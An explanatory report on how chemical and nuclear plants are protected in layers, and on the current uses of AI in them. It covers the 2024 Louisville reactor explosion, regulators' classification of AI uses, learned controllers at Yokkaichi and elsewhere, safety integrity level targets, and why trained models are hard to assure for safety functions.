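# AI in Chemical and Nuclear Plants: Failures in Unforeseen Conditions and Incentives to Deploy Without Adequate Assurance

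## How a hazardous plant is controlled and protected

Chemical plants and nuclear power stations work with materials that can do great harm if they escape or overheat. Both industries control these materials with several layers of equipment and people. Until recently, those layers consisted of sensors, valves, fixed logic, trained operators, and steel and concrete structures. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to help with control, fault diagnosis, maintenance, advice to operators and licensing documents. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC), defines AI as technologies that can learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. A learned system can work well in conditions like those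 in its training data but badly in unfamiliar conditions, which is where accidents often begin. How much harm follows depends on which layer the AI belongs to and what other protection the plant has if the AI fails.

### One reactor, layer by layer

An exothermic reaction gives off heat. Operators may have to warm the ingredients to start it, but then they must remove heat fast enough to keep it under control. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a rule of thumb in *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) that the reaction rate, and so the heat produced, doubles with every 10 °C rise. Cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature gap between the contents and the coolant. Suppose a vessel is at 100 °C, and cooling water at 20 °C removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. If the contents warm to 130 °C,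 the gap grows from 80 to 110 degrees and the coolant removes about 1.4 times as much heat, but the reaction rate doubles three times and produces eight times as much. The excess heat speeds up the reaction further, which is called thermal runaway. Larger vessels are harder to cool because doubling every dimension gives eight times the contents but only four times the wall area to cool them through.

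Reactor 6 at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, exploded on 12 November 2024, killing two people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which has no enforcement powers, reconstructed the minutes before the explosion in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026).

The innermost layer was the process control system, which keeps a plant at its intended temperatures, pressures and flows. A sensor measured the pressure in the vessel. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer running fixed rules, compared the reading with a target and sent a signal to a positioner. The positioner adjusted the air pressure on an actuator, which turned a valve in the vent pipe. Opening the valve let out gas and steam, and the steam carried away heat. A separate loop sent either steam or cooling water through coils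 inside the vessel. At 2:17 p.m. operators set the targets at 12 pounds per square inch (psi) and 300 °F (149 °C), and once the pressure reached its target, the vent valve held it there for 16 minutes.

At 2:39 the valve closed without a signal. A minute later the controller signalled it to open fully, but it stayed shut. Investigators could not establish why, because the explosion wrecked the actuator and nobody found the positioner. Meanwhile, the temperature loop kept heating the vessel for about eight minutes, because it responded only to temperature and the contents had not yet reached 300 °F. Cooling water came on at 2:48 and briefly slowed the temperature rise.

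Alarms and operators form the next layer. The operators had already noticed the readings when the reactor's image on the control screen turned red at 2:52. A technician went out with a wrench but could not free the valve. The plant had written limits for operating the vessel safely, 75 psi and 355 °F, and an instruction to pull the fire alarm and evacuate if they were exceeded. But it had no alarm for either limit, and key staff did not know the figures. When the pressure passed 75 psi, the operators had about three and a half minutes to leave, but they carried on troubleshooting.

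Many reactors have a protection system that acts at this point. Its separate sensors, logic and valves automatically bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. On an exothermic reactor, it might apply emergency cooling, inject a chemical that stops the reaction, or dump the contents into a tank of cold water. The separation matters because a protection system that acted through the same vent valve would have been useless here. CSB's account of the final 18 minutes describes no such system acting.

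Pressure relief needs no software at all. Reactor 6 had a rupture disc, a metal membrane that bursts at a set pressure, followed by a spring-loaded relief valve. Both opened at 2:54, as designed. The pressure dipped, then climbed to 237 psi, more than three times what the vessel was rated for, and at 2:57 the vessel burst. CSB calculated that the relief system would have had to be four times larger. (Oddly, the rupture disc alone, without the narrower relief valve behind it, should have been enough.)

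The last layers of protection are containment and emergency response. The plant had a catch tank and a gas scrubber for vented material, but neither could contain a bursting vessel. The control room, 40 feet away, had no blast protection and collapsed on the people inside. Local officials told everyone within a mile to shelter indoors. Staff counted heads from memory, and one of the dead lay under the rubble for ten hours because colleagues had vouched for another man whose name sounded the same.

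A nuclear power station is protected in much the same way, with different hardware. Control systems hold power, temperature and coolant pressure at their set values, and operators work from alarms and written procedures. If a reading crosses a limit, the reactor protection system shuts down the chain reaction, typically by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel after shutdown, so other safety systems must keep cooling it. Relief valves protect the coolant circuit from overpressure. Containment plays a larger part than in most chemical plants. In *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts the fuel material, its metal cladding, the boundary of the coolant circuit and the containment building as successive barriers. Emergency plans cover the site and the surrounding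 area.

### Demands and failures

Engineers describe a protective layer by its safety functions. A safety function is a specific action that achieves or maintains a safe state against a specific hazard, such as "relieve the pressure if it reaches 75 psi". For nuclear plants, the IAEA groups these actions into controlling the chain reaction, removing heat, and confining radioactive material. An event that requires a safety function to act is called a demand. The stuck vent valve placed a demand on the operators and then on the relief system. Most safety functions are idle nearly all the time, so a fault in one can stay hidden for years.

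Some failures are random, such as a spring breaking or a circuit burning out unpredictably. Regular testing and spare equipment deal with these fairly well. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, data or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The Louisville relief system is a clear example. In 2012 the company tested the ingredients of one caramel recipe and saw a sharp rise in temperature and pressure. It enlarged the relief valves on the two reactors that made that recipe but did not investigate further. In 2021 it gave Reactors 5 and 6 the smaller relief design of Reactor 2, and skipped the hazard analysis because the design was a copy. After the explosion, CSB tested the matching relief valve from Reactor 5. It opened at 77 psi, within tolerance, so routine testing would not have revealed the design mistake. Software, including a trained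 model, does not wear out, so its failures are systematic.

A common-cause failure disables several supposedly independent safeguards, or several plants, together. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes one at a plant handling a slurry that solidified if it stopped moving. Workers had put the pressure control in manual, bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled the relief valves. The same habit of keeping production going had removed all three layers of protection. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise the same possibility for AI systems installed across several reactor sites, because one flaw could be present at all of them.

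Defence in depth means arranging layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. The IAEA sets out five levels: preventing abnormal operation, detecting and correcting it when it occurs, controlling the accidents the designers planned for, limiting severe accidents such as a melting core, and reducing the harm from any release. The levels should be as independent as reasonably practicable, especially the third and fourth. In its basic form, the method involves checking only whether a safeguard exists for each way things could go wrong. Plants also calculate probabilities, and standards set reliability targets for individual safety functions.

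### What "unforeseen" means

No plant can withstand everything, so designers choose a set of accidents and hazards, called the design basis, work out how bad each could get, and size the equipment to cope. For a batch reactor, HSE expects the worst case to include loss of cooling, loss of stirring, and wrong feed rates or temperatures, and expects designers to consider how much time there would be to act. Loss of cooling is the most frequent cause of runaway, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and CSB (2009) found that an inadequate cooling system probably started the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida. Nuclear designers also plan for some conditions beyond the design basis. IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), a set of training slides, stresses margins against "cliff edge effects", where slightly worse conditions bring much worse consequences.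 Equipment that forms the last defence against a large release needs margin even for hazards more severe than those in the design basis.

People use "unforeseen" loosely for three situations that call for different remedies.

One kind of unforeseen condition is a known hazard in an unexpected combination. Everyone at the slurry plant knew that the material could solidify and that pressure was dangerous, but nobody had prepared for a partial power trip on a day when all three safeguards were out of action.

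Another is a condition outside the design basis, meaning one that the design does not provide for, even if someone could have discovered it. Nobody had sized Reactor 6's cooling or relief for sugar breaking down rapidly in a closed vessel, because the plant's managers did not know that this could happen. The hazard was knowable, since the 2012 test had shown very similar behaviour, and laboratory tests after the accident found that the reaction could start within the reactor's normal temperature range.

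In the last, which is specific to learned systems, the designers knew of the condition but the training data lacks it. Louisville had no AI, but its records show how this could happen. A hazard study in 2008, 16 years before the accident, had listed vent valve failure among the causes of high pressure. Yet in six other batches of the same product that CSB examined, the pressure never passed 12.5 psi at the stage where the accident happened. A model trained on those batches would have had no example of a failed vent. Simulated vent failures could fill that gap, but simulation would not have helped with the sugar, because people who did not know about the decomposition would have left it out of the simulator.

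### How a learned model comes about

A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the most common kind of training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers then test the model on data that was not used in training. A good test score is evidence of how the model will perform in conditions that resemble the test data. If the training and test data both come from the same two years of calm operation, the score does not show how the model would perform when a valve sticks.

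The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an international technical report, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), adds that feeding in more ordinary observations can make matters worse by pulling the model away from rare but real behaviour. It also warns about models that keep learning in service. Developers can freeze a model's parameters after testing or let them keep changing, but if the parameters keep changing, the model in use gradually becomes different from the one that was tested.

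Three kinds of model matter for plants. One is a predictor, which estimates a value, such as the reactor's temperature in five minutes, from the last ten minutes of readings. The estimate can soon be compared with the actual reading, so errors are easy to measure, at least in conditions that occur.

A reinforcement-learning controller learns which actions to choose from a numerical score rather than a list of right answers. The score might reward output and penalise high pressure, and during training the controller tries actions and favours those that raise it. Training normally happens in simulation, because mistakes on a real reactor could be dangerous. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives an example from outside the process industries. Racing drones trained this way beat the Swiss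 champion by half a second, but human champions beat them easily after a small change to the track.

A language model learns from large quantities of text to produce more text. In a plant, it might search maintenance records, advise staff or draft documents. If someone connects it to other software, that software can carry out its text as a command. Its errors are harder to score than a predictor's because most sentences can't be checked against an instrument reading.

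### Automation and autonomy

Plants were largely automated long before machine learning, so the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation performs a specific task according to pre-defined rules. Their example is the reactor protection system, which acts when a reading passes a fixed limit. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before the system went into service. Reactor 6's controller was purely automated and turned on the cooling water at 305 °F regardless of other conditions.

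With fixed rules, an engineer can write down each response in advance and check it. Autonomy is attractive because a system can respond usefully to a situation that nobody listed, but because nobody listed it, nobody has checked the response. The regulators point out that a system can be autonomous without AI, and that much AI only informs a human decision. As autonomy increases, people tend to have less time to catch a fault.

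An AI system with little autonomy can still cause harm. The regulators describe a hypothetical system that analyzes maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies work the operator could cut. It controls nothing and is not part of the protection system. If its advice is poor, the turbine trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection system has to act more often than it should.

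## What AI does in chemical and nuclear plants today

As of late 2026, most of the AI that companies have publicly described in these plants searches documents or advises staff. A few learned controllers move valves in running chemical plants, where the conventional safety equipment remains in place, and one has adjusted a control rod in a university reactor. None of the companies or laboratories behind these systems reports giving a learned model a safety function.

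Vendors use "deployment" both for a controller that has run for years and for software that customers may choose to switch on. It helps to sort AI applications by how much harm a failure could do before asking how far along each one is.

### Sorting uses by consequence and autonomy

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) classify AI uses by how seriously a failure of the AI could affect safety or security, and by how much autonomy the AI has. Autonomy ranges from tools that help a person decide to systems that act under supervision or alone. These two axes divide AI uses into four regions.

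| | A person decides, with help from AI | AI acts, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three | Region four |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |

In region three, somebody can check the AI's output before acting on it. The regulators' examples are tools that help design or maintain safety systems. There is more time to catch a mistake, but a missed one could remain undetected in equipment the plant depends on, so the regulators want a robust process for verifying every output.

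Region four includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. People might be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. For example, a valve position calculated for this second is useless after a ten-minute review. Either the AI has to work properly, or something more robust has to handle its failures.

The regulators do not quantify any of this, and they state that their paper is neither guidance nor a requirement. They also warn that a use in the bottom row can still affect safety indirectly, as the turbine-maintenance adviser in their example would. The region depends as much on the use as on the software. For example, a search assistant belongs in region one when an engineer uses it to find a training record, but in region three when the engineer relies on its answer to plan work on an emergency cooling pump.

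### Assistants for nuclear staff

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon made a language-model assistant, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), available to nuclear plants across North America. Plants get access through their membership in three industry bodies that helped develop it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. The industry groups chose the company through a competitive process, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

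Atomic Canyon (2026) describes two working tools from a six-month pilot. A "knowledge assistant" answers plain-language questions from industry documents and cites the records it used. An "operating experience assistant" searches for relevant past events by meaning as well as by keyword, so an engineer with an odd pump vibration might find a similar case described in different words. A third tool, still in development when the first two launched, will guide staff through troubleshooting. It deserves the closest scrutiny because staff will use it when equipment is already malfunctioning, and some of that will be safety equipment.

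Atomic Canyon trained its models on public documents from the US nuclear regulator, and NIVA combines them with private industry material such as operating records and corrective procedures, Axios reports. The company also sells Neutron, which works inside a single station and connects to its procedures, maintenance history, engineering records and licensing documents. The first commercial installation was at Diablo Canyon in California in November 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The company described it as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

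The broadest claim about adoption comes from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had taken it, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* ("US nuclear reactors are starting to connect to AI"). This claim is easy to overinterpret. NIVA is open to every US reactor, so its launch alone would make "nearly all" true. "Most" is given without a count of plants or users. "Operations" must include paperwork, since these products mainly handle paperwork.

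The same summary covers Nuclearn, another start-up, whose software helps plants search large databases, find out how staff solved an earlier problem and file documents with the government faster. Nuclearn reports a customer base of more than 65 US partners, many of them conventional nuclear plants. This figure counts partners rather than reactors, so it cannot be compared with the 94 reactors.

Neither company's product, as described, has any connection to plant controls, so a wrong answer can do harm only if somebody acts on it. IT之家 reports that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term and thinks people will be involved in running the plants for a very long time. It is unclear whether staff will reliably notice wrong answers, and none of these accounts gives an error rate from the six months of piloting.

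### Advice to chemical plant operators

Chemical companies also use AI as an adviser, but the advice is usually a number, such as a temperature, flow or pressure. Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of chemicals with four carbon atoms, uses models daily at its plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The composition of the feed to these plants changes, and a full simulation of the best response takes too long to be much help during a shift. So the company's engineers ran more than a million simulations in advance and built faster models from the results, combined with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. The models recommend operating conditions within seconds, and an operator reviews each recommendation before changing anything.

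Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that average daily steam use on a column that separates 1-butene fell by 6% after operators got a dashboard based on AI models in late 2024. Evonik's researchers published the method and the result in a journal, which most companies in this field have not done. The 6% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may have contributed to the drop.

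Evonik is developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. The system would then control the process instead of advising operators, which would move it to the right-hand column of the regulators' model even if the AI model stayed the same. Operators would no longer review the results and catch errors in them.

Evonik is still at an earlier stage at its Singapore site. In April, Evonik and the software supplier Imubit (2026) announced a pilot there in which a model estimates the remaining life of a catalyst and runs "what-if" scenarios for throughput, yield and energy. The pilot is open-loop, meaning the model's output goes to people. In a closed loop, the output goes straight to the equipment, and the resulting measurements feed back into the controller. Imubit markets open-loop advice as a first step towards automation, but Evonik has committed only to reviewing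 the results.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The fullest public account of a learned controller moving valves in a chemical plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber, from substances with very similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady or product quality drops. The column runs partly on waste heat, which is nearly free, and partly on steam, which costs more. Rain or snow can disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

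The plant had tried and failed to automate its two most important valves with conventional control, so operators set them by hand and often had to adjust them when conditions changed. The most common conventional method, PID control, adjusts a valve according to the size of the current error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model of the plant that sets targets for the PID controllers.

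In August 2020 the plant's owner, JSR, and the control-equipment maker Yokogawa began a government-subsidised project to try reinforcement learning instead. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), and had already tried it on a training rig of three water tanks and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant.

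Yokogawa (2022) describes how the team went from there to controlling a live column. The team built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the algorithm on it. They then checked the controller against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and asked experienced operators whether they were happy with its instructions. According to a later Yokogawa case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered the controller's proposed valve positions into the control system by hand for a while. The team then connected the controller to the valves, and it ran for 840 hours without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

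The controller set only two valves. The existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in force, as did the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. The companies had also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned, and staff could stop it and return to ordinary control. Yokogawa describes the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems as separate equipment that operates alongside the production control system. It describes the interlocks, however, as functions of that control system, which the AI also worked through, so a fault in it could affect the AI and the interlocks together.

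If those safeguards work, a bad decision by the controller would waste steam and produce some off-specification butadiene, which would put the controller in region two. If it could upset the column faster than the safeguards can respond, it belongs in region four. A hazard analysis would determine which is true, but Yokogawa's accounts do not include one.

The published results of the 35-day trial are mostly descriptive. The product met its specification and went to customers, the column made good use of waste heat, and "basically, no human intervention was required". It is unclear how much intervention "basically" allows for. In Yokogawa's case study, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators rang several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since grown comfortable with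 it. The companies published no count of interventions, alarms or interlock trips, no record of how far the level strayed, and no list of the disturbances the controller faced. The trial was also too short to be likely to include a rare fault.

After a maintenance shutdown the trial resumed, and in March 2023 the plant formally adopted the controller. By then the plant belonged to ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's rubber business. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of stable control, with no problems observed as outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It also reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this figure is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it is not a 40% cut in the plant's total steam use.

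The companies also stated in the 2023 announcement that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute who helped to develop the algorithm, took this as a sign of robustness. Yet according to Yokogawa's case study, a new, more stable version of the model went into use in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Perhaps the old model would have kept working and the engineers improved it anyway, or perhaps the claim refers to a later shutdown. If the new version ran for the rest of the year, most of the operating experience belongs to a different model from the one in the 840-hour trial. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect owners to follow an agreed process for controlling changes to a more autonomous system, and that process depends on knowing which version did what.

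Yokogawa defines "autonomous control AI" as AI that can handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not met before. The trial did not fully test that ability. A year of Japanese weather is a real test, but bad weather was the known problem that prompted the project. Yokogawa's accounts do not cover how the controller behaved with a failed sensor, or with a stuck valve like the one at Louisville.

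The controller is still in routine use and holds the level within 5% of its target. The staff are building another model to try to reduce that to 2%. They also want to apply the method to the polymerisation plant downstream, which they expect to be difficult. The safety risks would also be greater there, because polymerisation usually gives off heat and the reaction can run away.

### Other plants where AI moves the valves

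ENEOS, the oil company in the same group, runs a separate system at its Kawasaki refinery, built with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists it as in regular operation on a butadiene extraction unit and on the unit that first separates crude oil into its main components. The crude unit has 930 sensors. The AI has run it continuously since January 2024, tracking 24 key factors and adjusting 13 valves at once, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). This is a much larger control task than the one at Yokkaichi, which involves two valves. By ENEOS's own assessment, the system is more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation.

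Yokogawa has since applied its algorithm in a more hazardous setting. In October 2025 the company announced that several FKDPP controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such units use an amine solvent to strip carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. The engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and again relied on the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use, with far fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way, and there is no figure for how many interventions remained. Each site has controllers trained for its own process, but a weakness in the shared algorithm could affect both.

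The petrochemical company Borouge has so far completed only a proof of concept, which it ran with Honeywell in a live production environment at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) lists potential gains that the companies infer from the trial, including up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. The "AI-driven control room" they have in mind does not exist yet, and the announcement does not specify which equipment, if any, the AI controlled directly.

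Companies announced two more projects in October 2026, but neither announcement is evidence of a working installation. Chemical Processing reports that Honeywell announced an AI platform to support operating decisions at Dangote's refinery in Nigeria, and that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced plans for AI agents that would monitor control systems and optimise energy use.

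### Learned control of a reactor

Nuclear operators have been slower to let AI control equipment. The clearest example so far is an experiment on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced the experiment on 13 July. Computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor through a cloud service in Virginia. The rod held the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand.

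The researchers first adjusted the reactor's power with an automatic digital control loop, which Idaho National Laboratory distinguishes from the later, learned stage. They then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the same two stages. Neither account explains whether the learned model chose the rod movements itself or adjusted the loop that chose them, a difference that would matter a good deal to anyone trying to check the system.

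The reactor's conventional safety systems could override the experiment throughout, including if Idaho sent a poor instruction. The test showed that a learned model can help make fine adjustments to a small reactor in steady operation. Power stations run at far higher power and are hardest to control when conditions change quickly. The laboratory published no figures for how long the learned stage lasted or how closely it held the power to its target. It also did not describe what would happen if the link between the three sites failed, which would not be a concern with an on-site controller.

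Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, which the trade magazine POWER describes as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The demonstration has been announced but has not yet taken place.

A Chinese proposal goes further and would use AI throughout a nuclear plant's life, from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the AI architecture at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It is designed for the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), a type of plant in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to help sustain the reactions in the fuel. Some coverage mistakenly treats ADANES as the name of an AI system. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes a China Daily report that lists the architecture's five layers: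 shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution".

Zaremba objects that language models are too opaque to provide the transparency that nuclear safety demands. This is a strong objection to putting one in charge of a reactor, though the outline does not specify what kind of model the control layer would use. If the fifth layer, "continuous evolution", means that the models keep learning while the plant runs, ADANES would also have the problem of models drifting from the versions that were tested. ADANES's AI is still a plan, and China is still developing the platform engineers would use to verify it. A control layer that ran a power reactor would fall in region four, where CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect some uses to be very hard to justify.

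## What must be shown before AI can carry a safety function

Before giving a learned model a safety function, a company would have to work out how reliable the function needs to be and then show that the model is that reliable. Engineers have an established method for setting the target. The method also matters for AI outside the safety function, because if an AI controller upsets the plant more often, the safety function must be more reliable.

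### Setting the target

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2003) sets out the bands in the first edition of IEC 61511:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
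|---|---|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 to 10 in a million |
| **SIL 2** | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
| **SIL 3** | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 to 10 in 100 million |
| **SIL 4** | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 to 10 in a billion |

The probability of failure on demand is the usual measure for a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly figures suit functions that act more often or all the time. The instrument maker PR electronics puts the dividing line at one demand a year. SIL 4 is rare in the process industries, and the IEC tells designers to avoid it where reasonably practicable because such high performance is difficult to achieve and maintain.

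Take a reactor vessel that can rupture if the pressure gets too high. For that to happen, something must upset the process, the protection system must fail to shut it down, and the relief valve must fail to open. Suppose upsets occur 0.1 times a year, the relief valve fails on 0.01 of demands, and the company will tolerate a rupture frequency of 5 in a million years. If p is the protection system's probability of failure on demand, then

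0.1 × 0.01 × p = 0.000005, so p = 0.005.

The protection system must fail on no more than one demand in 200. That is within the SIL 2 band, but meeting SIL 2 is not enough by itself, because the band extends to one failure in 100 demands.

Now suppose the company installs an AI controller that saves steam but upsets the process 0.6 times a year. The protection system and relief valve are unchanged, but the expected rupture frequency rises to 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.005, or 30 per million years, six times the target. To meet the target again, the protection system must fail on no more than about 0.0008 of demands, which is SIL 3. This can mean buying and maintaining more equipment. Under the 2003 edition, a SIL 2 function normally had to keep working with one failed sensor or valve, and a SIL 3 function with two.

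The multiplication assumes that the extra upsets are like the old ones. An AI controller might also cause new kinds of upset that develop faster or send more gas to the relief valve than its designers allowed for. If the valve is too small for the new upset, its chance of failing rises from 0.01 to close to 1.

The figures also have to be independent of each other. Suppose the AI and the protection system share a pressure sensor, and it starts to read low. The AI raises the pressure to compensate, and the protection system does not react. IEC 61511 forbids sharing such a device unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

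### Limits on credit for the control system

The 0.1 upsets a year in the example is close to the minimum the standard allows. Under the 2016 edition, a company may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, Ed Marszal explains in a podcast. Marszal heads the US safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that works on the standard. He says most companies round the limit to 0.1 a year.

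Marszal concedes that the figure is pessimistic, since it implies ten such failures a year in a plant with 100 control loops. But staff can often change an ordinary control loop without a formal review, so human error is more likely. A company that wants to claim a lower failure rate has to design the loop to the standard, as a safety-critical controller of SIL 1 or higher.

Under this rule, a company can't claim an upset rate below the minimum unless its learned controller meets the standard, even if the controller upsets the plant less often than the old one did. But if the controller causes more upsets, the company must count all the extra ones.

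An ordinary control system can also count as a layer of protection, within limits. On Kenexis' podcast, Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Many plants program the control system to turn the flame down when the flow drops, so that the protection system doesn't have to put the flame out. The company may assume that this safeguard reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten. It may count two such safeguards against the same accident, or one if the control system caused the upset, provided they are separate enough to justify the credit.

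These rules would matter at Yokkaichi, where the interlocks are functions of the control system that the AI works through. For an upset caused by the AI, a hazard analysis could credit the interlocks with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. The emergency shutdown system and any other separate safeguards would have to provide the rest of the required reduction.

### Why software needs a different kind of evidence

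For a valve, an engineer can check a target of 0.005 with simple arithmetic. Suppose the valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and staff test it once a year. Each fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 0.5% of the time, and the chance that it fails when needed is about 0.005. In practice the valve's figure would have to be lower, because the target covers the complete safety function, including sensors and logic. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop by the 61508 Association, also covers the effects of imperfect tests and common-cause failures.

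This arithmetic covers random hardware failures but leaves out systematic failures, which include all software failures. IEC acknowledges in a note to its SIL tables that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively.

The standards therefore regulate how people develop software. Developers write down what the software must do before they design and code it. They trace each requirement to the code and the test that covers it, and trace the code back to the requirements. IEC 61508 lists techniques for each stage, including restricted programming languages, mathematical proof, and tests that run every statement and every branch.

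The argument for good practices is that systematic failures come from mistakes people make in identifiable activities, and that disciplined work leaves fewer such mistakes. But nobody can derive a figure of 0.005 from a list of these practices.

### The rigour expected of nuclear software

IEC 61513 adapts IEC 61508 to nuclear control and protection systems, and IEC 60880 covers the software for the most important safety functions. Both nuclear standards are being revised. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French nuclear company Framatome produces reactor protection software under them.

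Framatome's engineers specify a protection function by drawing a diagram. They choose from more than 100 pre-tested blocks, such as "add" or "delay", and connect them with lines that show where each signal goes. A code generator turns the diagram into code in the C programming language.

A second program then compares the C code with the diagram. It checks that both have the same blocks and connections and that no block runs before the ones that feed it. The two programs must not share any source code, because a hidden fault in shared code could both introduce an error and prevent its detection.

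A compiler called CompCert translates the C code into machine instructions only after this check. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that this translation preserves the program's meaning. Users are not allowed to intervene between the diagram and the finished code.

CompCert produced slow code for copying blocks of memory. Other compilers produce faster code for this, but without the proof. Berard and Kreckel describe a faster method with its own proof. Together with a change to the code generator, the method made the routing of input signals 1.9 times as fast on average in tests on real hardware. It also reduced the amount of unproved code in the compiler, which strengthens the safety case. Framatome still has practical and administrative work to do before it can adopt the change.

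All this shows that the machine does what the diagram specifies, but the diagram could still be wrong. Berard and Kreckel expect that plants will always need comprehensive tests of the finished system.

### Where learned models break the assumptions

A compiler proved correct could guarantee that the computer performs exactly the additions and multiplications that make up a trained neural network. But no diagram specifies what the network should do, so nobody can check whether those are the right operations.

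ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, also explains that in machine learning, training data takes the place of the specification that conventional development starts from. The requirements are only implicit in the data, so an engineer can't point to the part of the model that meets a particular requirement.

Some tasks are also hard to specify. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, where the developers may not have thought of a person in a wheelchair. Careful engineering can sometimes avoid this problem. Existing standards for detecting people near machines break the task into steps with measurable requirements, such as how accurately a certain number of pixels must register.

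Most existing protection functions are easy to specify. "Close the feed valve at 75 psi" is a nearly complete specification, and a few conventional logic blocks can carry it out, so there is no reason to use AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also want the technology for each task to be as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it might fail. AI would be more useful for a task like recognising the start of a runaway from a faint pattern in 50 readings, but nobody knows how to write down a rule for that.

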